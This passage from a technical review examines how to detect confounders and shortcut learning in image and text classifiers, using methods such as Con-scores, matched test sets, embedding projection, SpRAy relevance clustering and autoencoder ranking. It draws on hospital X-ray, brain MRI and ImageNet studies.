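But a model that used only the lungs could also produce a gap like this. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Fluid around the lungs appeared in 46% of the Mount Sinai images and 12% of the NIH ones. Consolidation, a filling of the air spaces that is typical of pneumonia, appeared in 60% of the Mount Sinai images and 4% of the NIH ones. People without pneumonia may therefore have much worse-looking lungs at Mount Sinai than at NIH. Mount Sinai's labels also counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so the "true" classes had slightly different meanings at the two hospitals.

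Zech and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that varied only how common pneumonia was at each hospital. They built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. They trained a model on each dataset and tested it on held-out patients from the same two hospitals and on images from Indiana.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
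|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Sicker patients at Mount Sinai can't explain this pattern, because results on the original hospitals improved whichever hospital had more pneumonia. The improvement didn't carry over to Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the differences within the last column could be due to chance. But the gap between the two AUCs is clear in every row except the balanced one.

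A score plot is still a good first test because it takes very little work. If it shows a gap, the next step is to compare patients of similar severity, for example only inpatients with portable scans.

### The Con-score

The DeepRepViz tool adds a number to its plots, the Con-score, which is meant to combine encoding and use. To compute it for a variable c, Rane and colleagues fit a linear rule that predicts c from the last embedding, then compare the rule's weights v with the classifier's own weights w:

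Con(c) = R² · |cos θ|,

where R² measures how well the rule predicts c, and θ is the angle between v and w. (For a categorical variable they use a pseudo-R².) If R² is 0.8 and the directions are 60 degrees apart, the Con-score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. At 90 degrees it is 0, however well the embedding encodes the variable. In eight simulated datasets with two-dimensional embeddings, the score was highest when the boundary between the two values of c lined up with the boundary between the two labels.

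On brain scans from 12,000 UK Biobank participants, sex had the highest Con-score (0.35) of eight variables in the model that predicted chronic alcohol use. Age had the highest (0.3) in a model that predicted completion times for a trail-making test, a timed cognitive task. Neither model predicted well. The alcohol model's pseudo-R² was only 2.6%, and the trail-making model explained 6.6% of the variation in completion times. The 2023 version of the paper calls sex and age confounders, while the later version more cautiously describes their influence on the predictions. The caution makes sense for age, because older people may really be slower at the task.

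The Con-score doesn't measure how strongly a variable affects the classifier's predictions. Halving all the classifier's weights halves the effect of sex on the score s, but it doesn't change the angle, so the Con-score stays the same. A Con-score of 0.35 could therefore belong to a model whose predictions hardly differ between men and women.

The Con-score also depends on the number of dimensions. These networks had only three units in the last layer, and two random directions in three dimensions have an average |cos θ| of 0.5, compared with about 0.02 in 2,048 dimensions. A perfectly encoded but irrelevant variable could easily get a Con-score of 0.5 in the narrow network and almost never would in the wide one, so Con-scores from different networks aren't comparable. The plot of the same layer also supports the result for sex, since it showed that most of the predicted drinkers were men.

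A more basic problem is that perpendicular directions don't guarantee independent outputs. Suppose that, among scans from the same scanner, h₁ and h₂ each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Switching to the other scanner raises h₁ by 0.8 and h₂ by 1. The best linear rule for identifying the scanner uses only h₂, because h₁ adds no information about the scanner once h₂ is known. If the classifier's score is h₁, its direction is perpendicular to the scanner rule's, so the Con-score is 0. Yet the two outputs have a correlation of 0.8 within each scanner, and switching scanners raises every patient's classifier score by 0.8.

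Rane and colleagues describe a high Con-score as necessary but not sufficient for a variable to be a confounder. This example shows that it isn't strictly necessary either.

The score can also change when the model's outputs don't. In the earlier example, the classifier used h₁ + h₂ and the probe used h₁ − h₂, so the Con-score was 0. Multiplying h₁ by 10 and dividing both rules' weights on it by 10 leaves every output the same but raises |cos θ| from 0 to 0.98. One remedy is to transform the embeddings before computing the score, so that all coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The cosine then equals the correlation between the two outputs. But this correlation is hard to interpret in a confounded collection, because the output of a perfect disease detector would also correlate with the hospital.

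The Con-score also can't distinguish a confounder, such as the scanner, from a mediator, such as the size of the hippocampus in Alzheimer's, as the team acknowledges. The score is useful for ranking a long list of variables, including continuous ones such as age, before testing the highest-ranked ones. For a variable with two values, the gap between the two groups' average classifier scores within each class is easier to interpret. This gap equals w·δ, where δ is the difference between the groups' average embeddings, and it doesn't depend on how the coordinates are scaled.

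### A balanced test set

If a model depends on a nuisance variable, its performance should fall on a test set balanced for that variable. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* after projecting the same images.

The study used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, of which 3% showed a fracture. A network trained on everyday photographs turned each X-ray into 2,048 numbers. In a t-SNE plot, the X-rays formed clusters by scanner and, within each scanner, smaller clusters by the side of the body shown. In PCA, the scanner also explained 59% of the variance along the first principal component and was the best predictor of eight of the first ten components.

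The network had never been trained to find fractures, so these plots describe the images and not a fracture classifier. The team then trained a classifier on the embeddings, and it detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Other models used the same embeddings to identify the scanner almost perfectly and to predict, with an AUC of 0.79, whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Hospital variables such as scanner, department and priority predicted fractures better (AUC 0.89) than the image did, and adding the image didn't improve the prediction.

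To find out what the 0.78 depended on, Badgeley and colleagues kept all 207 test X-rays with fractures and paired them with X-rays without fractures, which they chose in four ways. They chose the first set at random. For the other three, they picked the most similar X-ray still available, comparing more variables each time.

| X-rays without fractures | Total X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The full test set | 5,970 | 0.78 |
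| Random choice | 416 | 0.77 |
| Similar in age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 416 | 0.67 |
| Also similar in hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

The random choice raised the share of fractures from 3% to about 50% without changing the AUC, so neither the new proportion nor the smaller sample explains its later fall. With all the variables matched, the classifier did no better than chance (the 95% interval was 0.46 to 0.58). A researcher who balanced only age and sex, as one might do by habit, would have missed the problem.

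The table doesn't show how much each variable contributed. Matching patients on pain and falls also happened to even out the fracture rates of the two most common scanners, so part of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may be due to the scanner. Matching can also make the task harder by weakening real signs of risk. Thin bones are a risk factor that may be visible in an X-ray, but they are less useful for predicting fractures when the controls are of similar age and build.

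The classifier was also unusually likely to fail. It was a logistic regression on the first ten principal components, most of which reflected the scanner more than anything else. A fine fracture changes few pixels, so it probably contributes little to those components, and the team had also shrunk the images to 299 by 299 pixels. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a better fracture detector would perform. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a model from Adelaide by Gale and colleagues, the AUC was 0.99 on both the random and the fully matched sets. That model first located the hip joint and then examined it at a much higher resolution. Adelaide had fewer variables to match, but the comparison at least shows that a model can still perform well after matching.

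Accuracy can also miss what a model has learned about the disease. On a balanced version of the two-hospital test set, the model that combines signs and hospital has an accuracy of 50%, but its AUC is 0.65 overall and 0.80 within either hospital. The signs do affect its scores, but the hospital's effect is so much larger that they don't change any answers. The same could be true to a lesser degree of the 0.52 for hip fractures, which also combines patients from several scanners. Reporting the AUC within each scanner as well would show whether the model retained any ability to detect fractures.

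Balanced sets can be very small. The random test set of 200 from the two hospitals yields only about 40 patients, ten of each kind, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Glocker and colleagues drew patients with replacement to build larger balanced sets from chest X-ray collections. This partly removed the differences in error rates they had seen between racial groups and between the sexes. But in the hospital example, drawing the same ten patients repeatedly would add no information about other patients like them.

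### Changing the input

The most direct test is to change the nuisance variable in an image, leave everything else alone, and recompute the score. In the two-hospital example, the model that uses both clues gives a healthy-looking image from A a 69% probability of disease. If the researcher could replace every trace of A with the corresponding trace of B, the probability would drop to 3%. Since the patient is the same in both images, a difference in severity can't explain the change.

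Some nuisance variables are easy to change. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that portable X-rays from the emergency department had inverted colours, with air appearing white, while those from the inpatient wards did not. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Inverting an image loses no information, so a researcher could invert the ward images and see whether their pneumonia scores fall.

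Inverting a ward image would still not make it match the emergency images, which also had distinctive text on them. The inverted image would have the colours of an emergency image but the text of a ward image. No training image would have had that combination, so the network's score might change only because the image was unusual.

Covering a mark is riskier. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the X-ray to indicate left or right, and tokens differ between hospitals. Covering the token may also cover part of the patient, and the blank patch is a new feature. It may also remove little of the information about the hospital. When Zech's team divided the images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough for the network to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. If the score stays the same after the token is covered, the classifier may still be using information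 about the hospital from the rest of the image.

Other changes can damage the signs of disease. Stronger JPEG compression may erase a small lesion along with the traces of the original file, and recolouring a tissue slide can weaken the contrasts pathologists rely on. Scanning the same people on both machines avoids such damage but is rarely practical for a large collection.

A control helps to distinguish the classifier's reliance on a token from damage caused by the edit. A researcher who covers a token should also cover an equally large patch in another corner and compare the two changes in score. Swapping the marks in both directions also helps. A classifier that associates A with disease should give lower scores when A's images acquire B's mark, and higher scores when B's images acquire A's. If both swaps lower the score, the editing itself is a more likely cause.

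### Removing a direction from the embedding

Scanner effects are often too diffuse to edit in the image, but a researcher can try to remove them from the embedding. For a direction u of length 1, the calculation is

h′ = h − (u·h)u,

and the classifier's score changes by −(u·h)(w·u). If w is perpendicular to u, nothing happens. Using a probe's weights as u brings back the problem with the Con-score, because those weights may not point in the direction in which the scanner moves the embeddings. The difference between the scanners' average embeddings is a better choice, provided that the researcher computes it within each diagnosis.

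The earlier PCA example shows what goes wrong otherwise. The hospital is on the first coordinate (plus or minus 3) and the disease is on the second (plus or minus 1). Because 90% of A's patients were sick and 90% of B's were healthy, the second coordinate averaged 0.8 at A and −0.8 at B. Subtracting each hospital's average removes the hospital from the first coordinate, as intended, but it also moves A's sick patients from 1 to 0.2 on the disease coordinate and B's healthy patients from −1 to −0.2. These two groups make up 900 of the 1,000 patients, and the distance between them on that coordinate shrinks from 2 to 0.4. The correction would greatly change the scores of a classifier that used only the disease coordinate, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the classifier had been using the hospital. Comparing sick patients at A with sick patients at B instead gives a difference of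 6 on the first coordinate and 0 on the second, so removing that direction would not change the disease coordinate.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, applied this kind of removal to embeddings of 230,697 chest X-rays from six foundation models. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they fitted a linear regression to predict the embedding from the characteristic and subtracted the prediction. They then retrained linear classifiers for ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and measured how far the AUC fell.

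| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it from the embedding | Average fall in AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of the 24 characteristics to predict, but removing it made almost no difference. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding in the data explained about half of the variation in the falls, and the choice of embedding model explained practically none. This fits the experiment by Kömen and colleagues, in which the mix of training patients determined how much harm the hospital signature did.

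Heart failure had the largest effect, but it isn't necessarily a shortcut. It can enlarge the heart and cause fluid to collect in the chest, and both are among the ten findings. Subtracting everything in the embedding that varies with heart failure therefore removes some of the evidence a radiologist would use.

A small fall is also ambiguous, because the team retrained the classifiers after each removal. If the original classifier had used sex, the retrained one could have compensated with other features. The experiment measures whether a classifier needs the characteristic. To find out whether an existing classifier uses it, the researcher has to keep the original weights and apply them to the altered embeddings.

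The removal was also incomplete. A small nonlinear network could still predict sex from the altered embeddings with an AUC of 0.97, and race with an AUC of 0.91. This matters more for a classifier with several layers after the embedding, which could use what remains, than for a linear output layer. Kim and colleagues also tried a nonlinear removal on five of the characteristics and got the same ranking, with heart failure and age at the top and sex and race at the bottom.

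Another option is to retrain the whole network so that its embeddings no longer encode the scanner. Souza, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *HarmonyTM*, did this with a Parkinson's classifier and data from 83 centres, many of which had scanned only healthy people or only patients. They alternated between training a layer to identify the scanner and training the rest of the network to make that layer fail. The accuracy of scanner prediction fell from about 53% to 30%, while accuracy for Parkinson's rose from 72% to 76%. The network detected more of the patients (83%, up from 67%) but correctly classified fewer of the healthy people (69%, down from 75%).

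The higher accuracy suggests that the network didn't need information about the scanner, but it doesn't show how much the original network relied on it. The procedure produces a different network, and some of the improvement may come from the extra training. The lower accuracy for healthy people may mean that the original network used the scanner to recognise some of them, or that the procedure removed real signs of health along with the information about the scanner. Testing the original network on a test set balanced by scanner would help distinguish these explanations.

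## Can a projection find a confounder that nobody recorded?

To run any of the tests in the previous section, a researcher needs a record of each image's scanner or hospital to colour the points by. Without that record, a projection can still show that the images fall into groups, but someone has to look at the images in each group and work out what they share. Researchers have found real faults this way, mostly ones that are easy to see and affect many images. This approach works much less well when only a handful of images break the pattern.

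### Outlining clusters by hand

*Detecting Unforeseen Data Properties with Diffusion Autoencoder Embeddings using Spine MRI data* (Graf, Hunecke and colleagues, 2024) uses MRI scans of the neck, chest and lower back from 11,186 people in the German National Cohort, a large health study. The embeddings came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. The autoencoder was trained without labels, so its embeddings describe the scans, not how a diagnostic classifier works.

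The team made a t-SNE plot and coloured it by several recorded variables. The scans did not visibly cluster by year. However, a few clusters of neck scans lay apart from the rest, and colouring by centre linked them to Essen, Neubrandenburg and Mannheim.

The centre was recorded, but knowing the city doesn't explain why its scans look different. To find out, Graf and colleagues outlined the clusters by hand, labelled the images inside each outline, and trained an image classifier to predict the label. They then used GradCAM, which highlights the parts of an image that raise a class's score. It highlighted the right edge of the images, where the back of the neck is. Finally, they averaged 1,000 images from each cluster and compared the averages.

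In the Essen cluster, the whole body was about 43 millimetres higher in the image than elsewhere. Either the staff there moved people deeper into the scanner or the software chose a different field of view, but the images don't show which. In the Neubrandenburg and Mannheim clusters, the neck had a different curve, which the team attributes to the scanner's neck support. The Neubrandenburg scans in the separate cluster were all from the second and third years of the study, so something at that centre probably changed after the first year. Nobody had recorded these differences or their possible causes as variables.

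Neck position would have become a confounder if Neubrandenburg had also recruited more people with neck pain, because a classifier could then have learned to diagnose neck pain from the support.

Averaging 1,000 images is much safer than looking at five, because people can find something in common in almost any handful of pictures. If a person might notice any of 50 unrelated features, each present in half of the images, the chance that five random images all share at least one is 1 − (31/32)⁵⁰, or about 80%. Anyone who inspects a cluster should therefore also look at images of the same class from outside it, ideally without knowing which are which.

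Averages can show a shift in position, but they are much less useful for a faint texture, and one difference in the same study remained unexplained. The embeddings separated men from women, but about 760 people had at least one scan on the wrong side. The team checked the records and found that the recorded sex was correct. For 34 people, all three scans were on the wrong side. Fewer than one such person would be expected by chance, so the cause must be some lasting property of these people's bodies. GradCAM highlighted the whole spine, which gave no clue. Radiologists suggested hormonal or growth differences that the eye can't see. When the team trained new classifiers to predict sex, they were right for 98% to 99% of people overall, but at best for 70% to 95% of this group, depending on the network. The projection had identified people for whom a classifier would do badly, although nobody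 could say what their scans had in common.

### Clustering explanations instead of embeddings

An embedding encodes many properties that don't affect the score, and its clusters may reflect any of them. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues therefore clustered explanations of the model's predictions, using a method called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy).

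It starts from a map of how much each pixel contributed to the score, which comes from a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides the score among the numbers in the last layer according to their contributions. If two numbers contributed 3 and 1 to a score of 4, they get relevances of 3 and 1. It then divides each of these relevances among the numbers in the layer before, and so on back to the pixels. The pixels' relevances add up to the score:

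Σ Rₚ = f(x).

A pixel with a positive relevance raised the score and one with a negative relevance lowered it. SpRAy then processes all the images of one class, such as "horse":

1. Compute a relevance map r for each image and shrink it, which saves time and makes the result more robust.
2. Connect each map to its nearest neighbours, and give each connection the similarity sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² / 2σ²). All other pairs get zero.
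3. Put the similarities in a matrix S and each map's total similarity on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute L = I − D⁻¹S, known as the graph Laplacian.
4. Find the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each map has one entry in each eigenvector, and these entries are its new coordinates.
5. Run a clustering algorithm on the new coordinates, and plot them with t-SNE or UMAP.
6. Look at the images and maps in each cluster, and decide whether the model had a good reason for its answer.

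A case with four maps shows why the eigenvectors help. Suppose maps 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to the rest, and the same is true of maps 3 and 4. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0, 2 and 2. The two eigenvectors for 0 can be written as (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so maps 1 and 2 are both placed at (1, 0) and maps 3 and 4 at (0, 1). The number of zero eigenvalues always equals the number of unconnected groups. Groups in real data usually have a few weak connections, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

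Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One of their two classifiers used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising an image. SpRAy divided this classifier's relevance maps for the horse photographs into four groups. In one group the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it was on a small copyright tag, with portrait photographs in one group and landscape photographs in the other. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag, and nobody had noticed it in years of using the benchmark.

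The team edited photographs to confirm that the classifier used the tag. Cutting the tag out of a horse photograph greatly weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The other classifier, a neural network, gave almost the same output with or without the tag.

A fault involving image padding is a better argument for SpRAy than the famous tag, which the team had already found by looking at individual maps. They had missed the padding fault when they inspected the neural network's maps for all 20 classes by eye. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and SpRAy revealed a group of images that the network recognised partly by this padding. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

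### How the two kinds of plot differ

A plot of relevance maps comes closer than a plot of embeddings to showing what the classifier uses, because it groups images by what contributed to the score rather than by what the network encodes. If the network encodes the scanner in a coordinate to which the classifier gives zero weight, the scanner can dominate the embedding plot and be absent from the relevance plot.

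Relevance maps can't fully establish that a feature affects the score, because contributions can cancel. In the example from the previous section, the classifier's score was h₁ + h₂, and switching scanners raised h₁ by 1 and lowered h₂ by 1. The relevances at that layer are h₁ and h₂, so maps from the two scanners would differ and might form two clusters, although the scanner has no effect on the score. Confirming an effect still requires an edit like the one to the Ferrari photograph.

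Pixel maps also depend on where a feature appears in the image. This is probably why one tag produced two clusters, since its position relative to the frame differs between portrait and landscape photographs. The stain on a tissue slide covers the same pixels as the tumour, so a pixel map can look the same whether the network relied on the cells or on their colour. In such cases, Delzer and Bender recommend computing the relevances at a deeper layer, where colour and shape may affect different numbers. But people can't view these relevances as a meaningful picture, so they have to work out what a cluster means from the images alone.

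Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, describe three free programs. Zennit computes the relevances, CoRelAy does the clustering and projection, and ViRelAy displays the plot in a web browser next to the original images and their relevance maps. Users can select a group of points to see what it contains. A benchmark like ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to inspect each one carefully. Anders and colleagues mention an extension of SpRAy that ranks the classes by how cleanly their clusters separate, so a user can start with the most suspicious ones.

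### An independent test of SpRAy

Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy recovers a confounder when the right answer is known. They needed SpRAy because many methods for correcting a model require a label for whether the confounder is present in each image, and such labels rarely exist.

One study used small datasets of 1,000 images, split into two classes of 500. In one version of each dataset, 490 images in each class followed a pattern and 10 broke it. For instance, most smiling faces had a bold watermark and most unsmiling faces had a faint one. The researchers trained a network on each dataset, computed relevances at various layers, and tried four automatic clustering algorithms (k-means, agglomerative clustering, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN).

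The automatic clusters almost never gave usable labels, although DBSCAN's occasionally did. Delzer and Bender suspect that the extreme difference in group size was to blame. That explanation fits k-means, which minimises the total squared distance between points and the centre of their cluster. Suppose that 490 points are spread evenly along a line of length 1, and another 10 sit together further along. If k-means has to form two clusters, it will split the 490 unless the 10 are at least about two lengths from the middle of the large group, because splitting the large group reduces the total more than isolating the small one. DBSCAN finds dense regions separated by sparse ones, so group size affects it less.

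The researchers got much better results by plotting the new coordinates with t-SNE and UMAP and outlining clusters by hand in ViRelAy. The table covers the version with ten exceptions per class, and its counts follow from the group sizes and percentages that Delzer and Bender report.

| Images | Confounder | Outlined as exceptions | Real exceptions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark squares | Brightness of background | 10 | 10 |
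| Bright squares | Brightness of background | 11 | 9 |
| Faces, not smiling | Strength of watermark | 30 | 6 |
| Faces, smiling | Strength of watermark | 12 | 7 |
| Healthy tissue (Camelyon17) | Hospital's colour cast | No usable clusters | – |
| Tumour tissue (Camelyon17) | Hospital's colour cast | 11 | 8 |
| Faces, blond and not blond | Sex | No usable clusters | – |

The outlines were nearly perfect on the squares, which are synthetic images with a very simple confounder. They were worst on unsmiling faces, where only six of the 30 outlined images (20%) were real exceptions. That is still ten times the exceptions' share of the class, and the outline included six of the ten exceptions. A person who already suspected the watermark would see the connection, but someone who didn't might well decide that the cluster was about something else, because the other 24 faces had the usual faint watermark.

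The small number of exceptions probably explains part of the problem, since ten faces can differ in so many ways that their relevance maps have little in common. But it can't be the only reason. In another version of the tissue data, the healthy images were split evenly between the two hospitals, yet their labels were right only about 67% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In the same dataset, 9 of the 11 tumour images outlined as exceptions really were exceptions.

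SpRAy failed even when the network relied on the confounder. On a balanced test set, the tissue network with ten exceptions in each class was right 55.3% of the time, barely better than chance, so it must have relied heavily on the hospital. Weak reliance on the confounder is a more plausible explanation for SpRAy's failure on hair colour. That network's accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of hair colour and sex, was 72.7%, which suggests that it relied less on sex than the tissue network did on the hospital.

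### Finding a different confounder

In two cases the clusters reflected something that Delzer and Bender hadn't planted. A few tissue images from one hospital had a black bar across part of the picture, and in this dataset they all happened to show healthy tissue. These images stood out so much that they hid the difference in colour. With the hair-colour data, the plots often grouped faces by background colour instead of by sex.

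Delzer and Bender reasonably count both as failures, because they needed labels for the confounder they had chosen. For someone looking for a fault that nobody has recorded, though, the black bar is a good find. It was perfectly associated with the label in the data, it had no medical meaning, and the researchers hadn't known that it mattered. They didn't test whether the network used the bar or the background, since they had no labels for either. But an analyst who found the bar, removed those images and stopped there would still have a network that mostly recognised the hospital.

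The hand-drawn results are probably better than an ordinary user could expect, because Delzer and Bender knew what they were looking for and could tell a good plot from a bad one while they adjusted the settings. They doubt that someone with no prior knowledge of the confounder could reproduce their results. Of these settings, the choice of layer mattered most. For the squares, a middle layer gave clearer groups than one near the end, but for most of the other datasets the best layer was the last or second-to-last before the output. Clear-looking heatmaps didn't reliably lead to clear clusters.

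Label errors can also mislead people trying to repair the model. On the smiling faces, one correction method reached an average accuracy over the four groups of 68.7% with true labels and 57.0% with SpRAy's labels. Another did slightly better with SpRAy's labels (59.6%) than with true labels (56.3%). This difference is probably noise, because the data used to choose between versions of the corrected model contained only two exceptions per class.

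### Ranking the dimensions of an autoencoder

Another way to reduce the work is to have a person judge a short list of candidate features instead of outlining clusters. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, do this with a variational autoencoder trained so that the numbers in each embedding tend to vary independently. Each embedding has 10 or 32 numbers, depending on the dataset, and ideally each number controls a single property, such as colour or size.

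They rank the numbers by how closely each is associated with the label, using two scores. The first is the Wasserstein distance between a number's distributions in two classes. If the classes are the same size, you can calculate it by sorting the values in each class and averaging the gaps between values in the same position. If the values are 1, 2 and 3 for good lemons and 2, 4 and 6 for bad ones, the distance is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. With more than two classes, the score is the largest distance between any pair. The second score uses a linear classifier that predicts the label from all the numbers. Each number's score is the sum of the absolute weights the classifier gives it.

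A person then reviews the highest-ranked numbers. For a given image, the software changes one number step by step while holding the others fixed, and uses the autoencoder to generate an image at each step. In a collection of lemon photographs, changing one number made the lemon larger or smaller in the frame. Close-ups were mostly of bad lemons and distant shots mostly of good ones. Müller and colleagues believe nobody had reported this shortcut before.

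In all six datasets tested, the shortcut was among the top three numbers on both scores. In chest X-rays for COVID-19, it was the patient's position. In a collection of real and fake speech, converted to images, it was the length of the silence at the start. In a set of celebrity faces, it was sex. Heatmaps from an ordinary classifier, used for comparison on the faces, highlighted the hair, forehead and eyes, but none of them made the role of sex obvious.

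The rule of reviewing only three numbers is based on these six datasets, and researchers already knew about the shortcuts in several of them. A variational autoencoder separates properties well only if they vary independently, but a confounder is by definition associated with the label, and so usually with the real signs of disease. In the COVID-19 data, changing the number that moved the patient in the image also changed the appearance of the lungs. Müller and colleagues argue that a person can still recognise the shortcut when properties are mixed in this way.

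Faint traces are likely to be a bigger problem. An autoencoder that compresses each image to 32 numbers has to use them for whatever most affects the picture, so it may drop a subtle scanner signature that a classifier could still exploit. The ranking also describes only the dataset, not any particular classifier. It is most useful before training, when there is still time to collect better data.

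### PCA within one class

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, start from a trained classifier instead. They take the embedding h of each training image in one class and multiply each coordinate by the classifier's weight for that class:

gⱼ = wⱼhⱼ.

The score for the class is the sum of these products plus a constant, so a coordinate with zero weight drops out. They then run PCA on the vectors g. For a principal direction v, the contribution to an image's score is

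α = (v₁ + v₂ + … ) · (v·(g − ḡ)),

where ḡ is the average of g over the class. The score equals the sum of all the α values plus a constant that is the same for every image.

The first factor deals with the cancellation that can mislead SpRAy. In the example with the score h₁ + h₂, PCA may well find the direction (1, −1)/√2. Its entries add up to zero, so α is zero for every image, which correctly removes the scanner from the search. Because PCA finds variation within the class, the method can also miss a confounder that is present in every image of the class, since such a confounder is part of the average ḡ.

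The network was a ResNet-50, so each class had 2,048 components. For each of the 128 components with the most variance, the software started from a plain grey image and altered it to increase α. It kept the ten components whose altered images the network most confidently assigned to the class. Altering images this way requires a network trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to its input, because with an ordinary network the result would look like noise.

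For each component, a researcher looked at the altered image, the five training images with the highest α, and heatmaps. The researcher marked a component as spurious if these mainly showed something other than the object. For "hummingbird", one component showed a bird feeder, which appears in 15% of that class's training images.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes in ImageNet. A second person reviewed the 337 marked components and rejected 15, which left 322 in 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained the suspect feature but not the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", sometimes even when bees were on the feeder. These errors are much stronger evidence than the labeller's opinion, and they show that the fault wasn't limited to the network used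 in the search.

The second person reviewed only marked components, so the check could catch false alarms but not features that the first person had overlooked. The procedure shows that one expert can screen a very large benchmark in about two working days, but it doesn't measure how often people name the true fault. To measure that, an experimenter would plant a known confounder in some models, leave others clean, and show the clusters or components to people who don't know which models are which. The clean models are needed because people who expect a fault will tend to find one.

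### Replacing inspection with automatic tests

With text, a program can do much of the inspection, because it can check for a suspicious pattern directly. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), which uses no projection, gives a language model batches of training examples without their labels and asks it to propose superficial patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A pattern might be "the second sentence contains the word *never*".

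The program then runs every pattern on the data and tests whether it is associated with a label, correcting for the number of tests. It keeps only the patterns that pass again on a separate part of the data. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In this dataset, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times higher when *never* is present.

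This association is in the data, so two further steps test whether the classifier uses it. The first tests whether the classifier gives the associated label unusually often to examples that contain the pattern but have a different true label. In the second, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and another model checks the rewrites. The classifier counts as using the pattern if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by a statistically significant amount.

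This process tested ten patterns on two classifiers trained on MNLI. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Examining the data alone would not have revealed this difference. On a sentiment task, the method found associated patterns, but the classifiers used none of them.

By default, the rewriting removes all the confirmed patterns in an example at once, so a shift credited to *never* may partly come from another pattern removed with it. The main patterns it found in MNLI, negation and overlapping words, were also well known to researchers, and the language model that proposed them may have been trained on text that described them. Finding them is therefore weaker evidence for the method than finding a fault nobody had described. The approach also requires a person or model to write the pattern as a rule, which is easy for a word but very hard for the look of a particular laboratory's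 stain.

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) break a vision network's calculations down into thousands of "concepts", each active in only a small share of cases. They flag a concept as spurious if it strongly influences a class but rarely appears with it. This method flagged graffiti for the ImageNet class "freight car" and, again, the bird feeder for "hummingbird". The flagging is automatic, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to look at images to find out what a flagged concept is.

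Their rule would also fail on the two-hospital collection. Hospital A supplied 90% of the sick patients, so a concept for its scanner would often appear with the class "sick". The concept would also strongly influence the score, so the method would classify it as a genuine sign of the disease. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by counting how often concepts appear together in images from three different datasets. To do the same, a hospital would need scans of sick patients from other hospitals, and it could simply test the classifier on those scans.

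## What can a projection miss?

Researchers sometimes make a projection hoping to see no pattern. In *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer's disease dementia assessment*, Qiu, Miller and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise dementia in MRI scans from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), which pools data from 21 research centres. To check for confounding, they made t-SNE plots of the scans and of the embeddings in the network's penultimate layer, and coloured both by centre and by scanner manufacturer. They say they did this to ensure that biases from sites and scanners "could not be learned by a predictive model". They saw no obvious clusters.

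A well-mixed t-SNE plot is weak evidence that the embeddings don't encode which centre a scan came from, and it can't show what another network would learn from the same scans. The plot of the raw scans is even weaker evidence, because Qiu's team first shrank the scans by a factor of eight along each axis. Each remaining value replaces 512 original ones, which probably removes any fine texture that distinguishes the scanners.

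The NACC scans did form a cluster in the plot of the embeddings, apart from those of the seven other studies used for testing. Qiu and colleagues expected this, because they had trained the network on NACC. The study a scan came from can't have been a confounder during training, since all the training scans came from NACC. But the cluster suggests that the embeddings still encoded the source of a scan after the processing meant to make the scans comparable, although it could also reflect differences between the studies' patients.

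The team's other evidence is stronger. They computed the mutual information between the diagnosis d and the centre c,

I = Σ p(c, d) log [p(c, d) / (p(c) p(d))],

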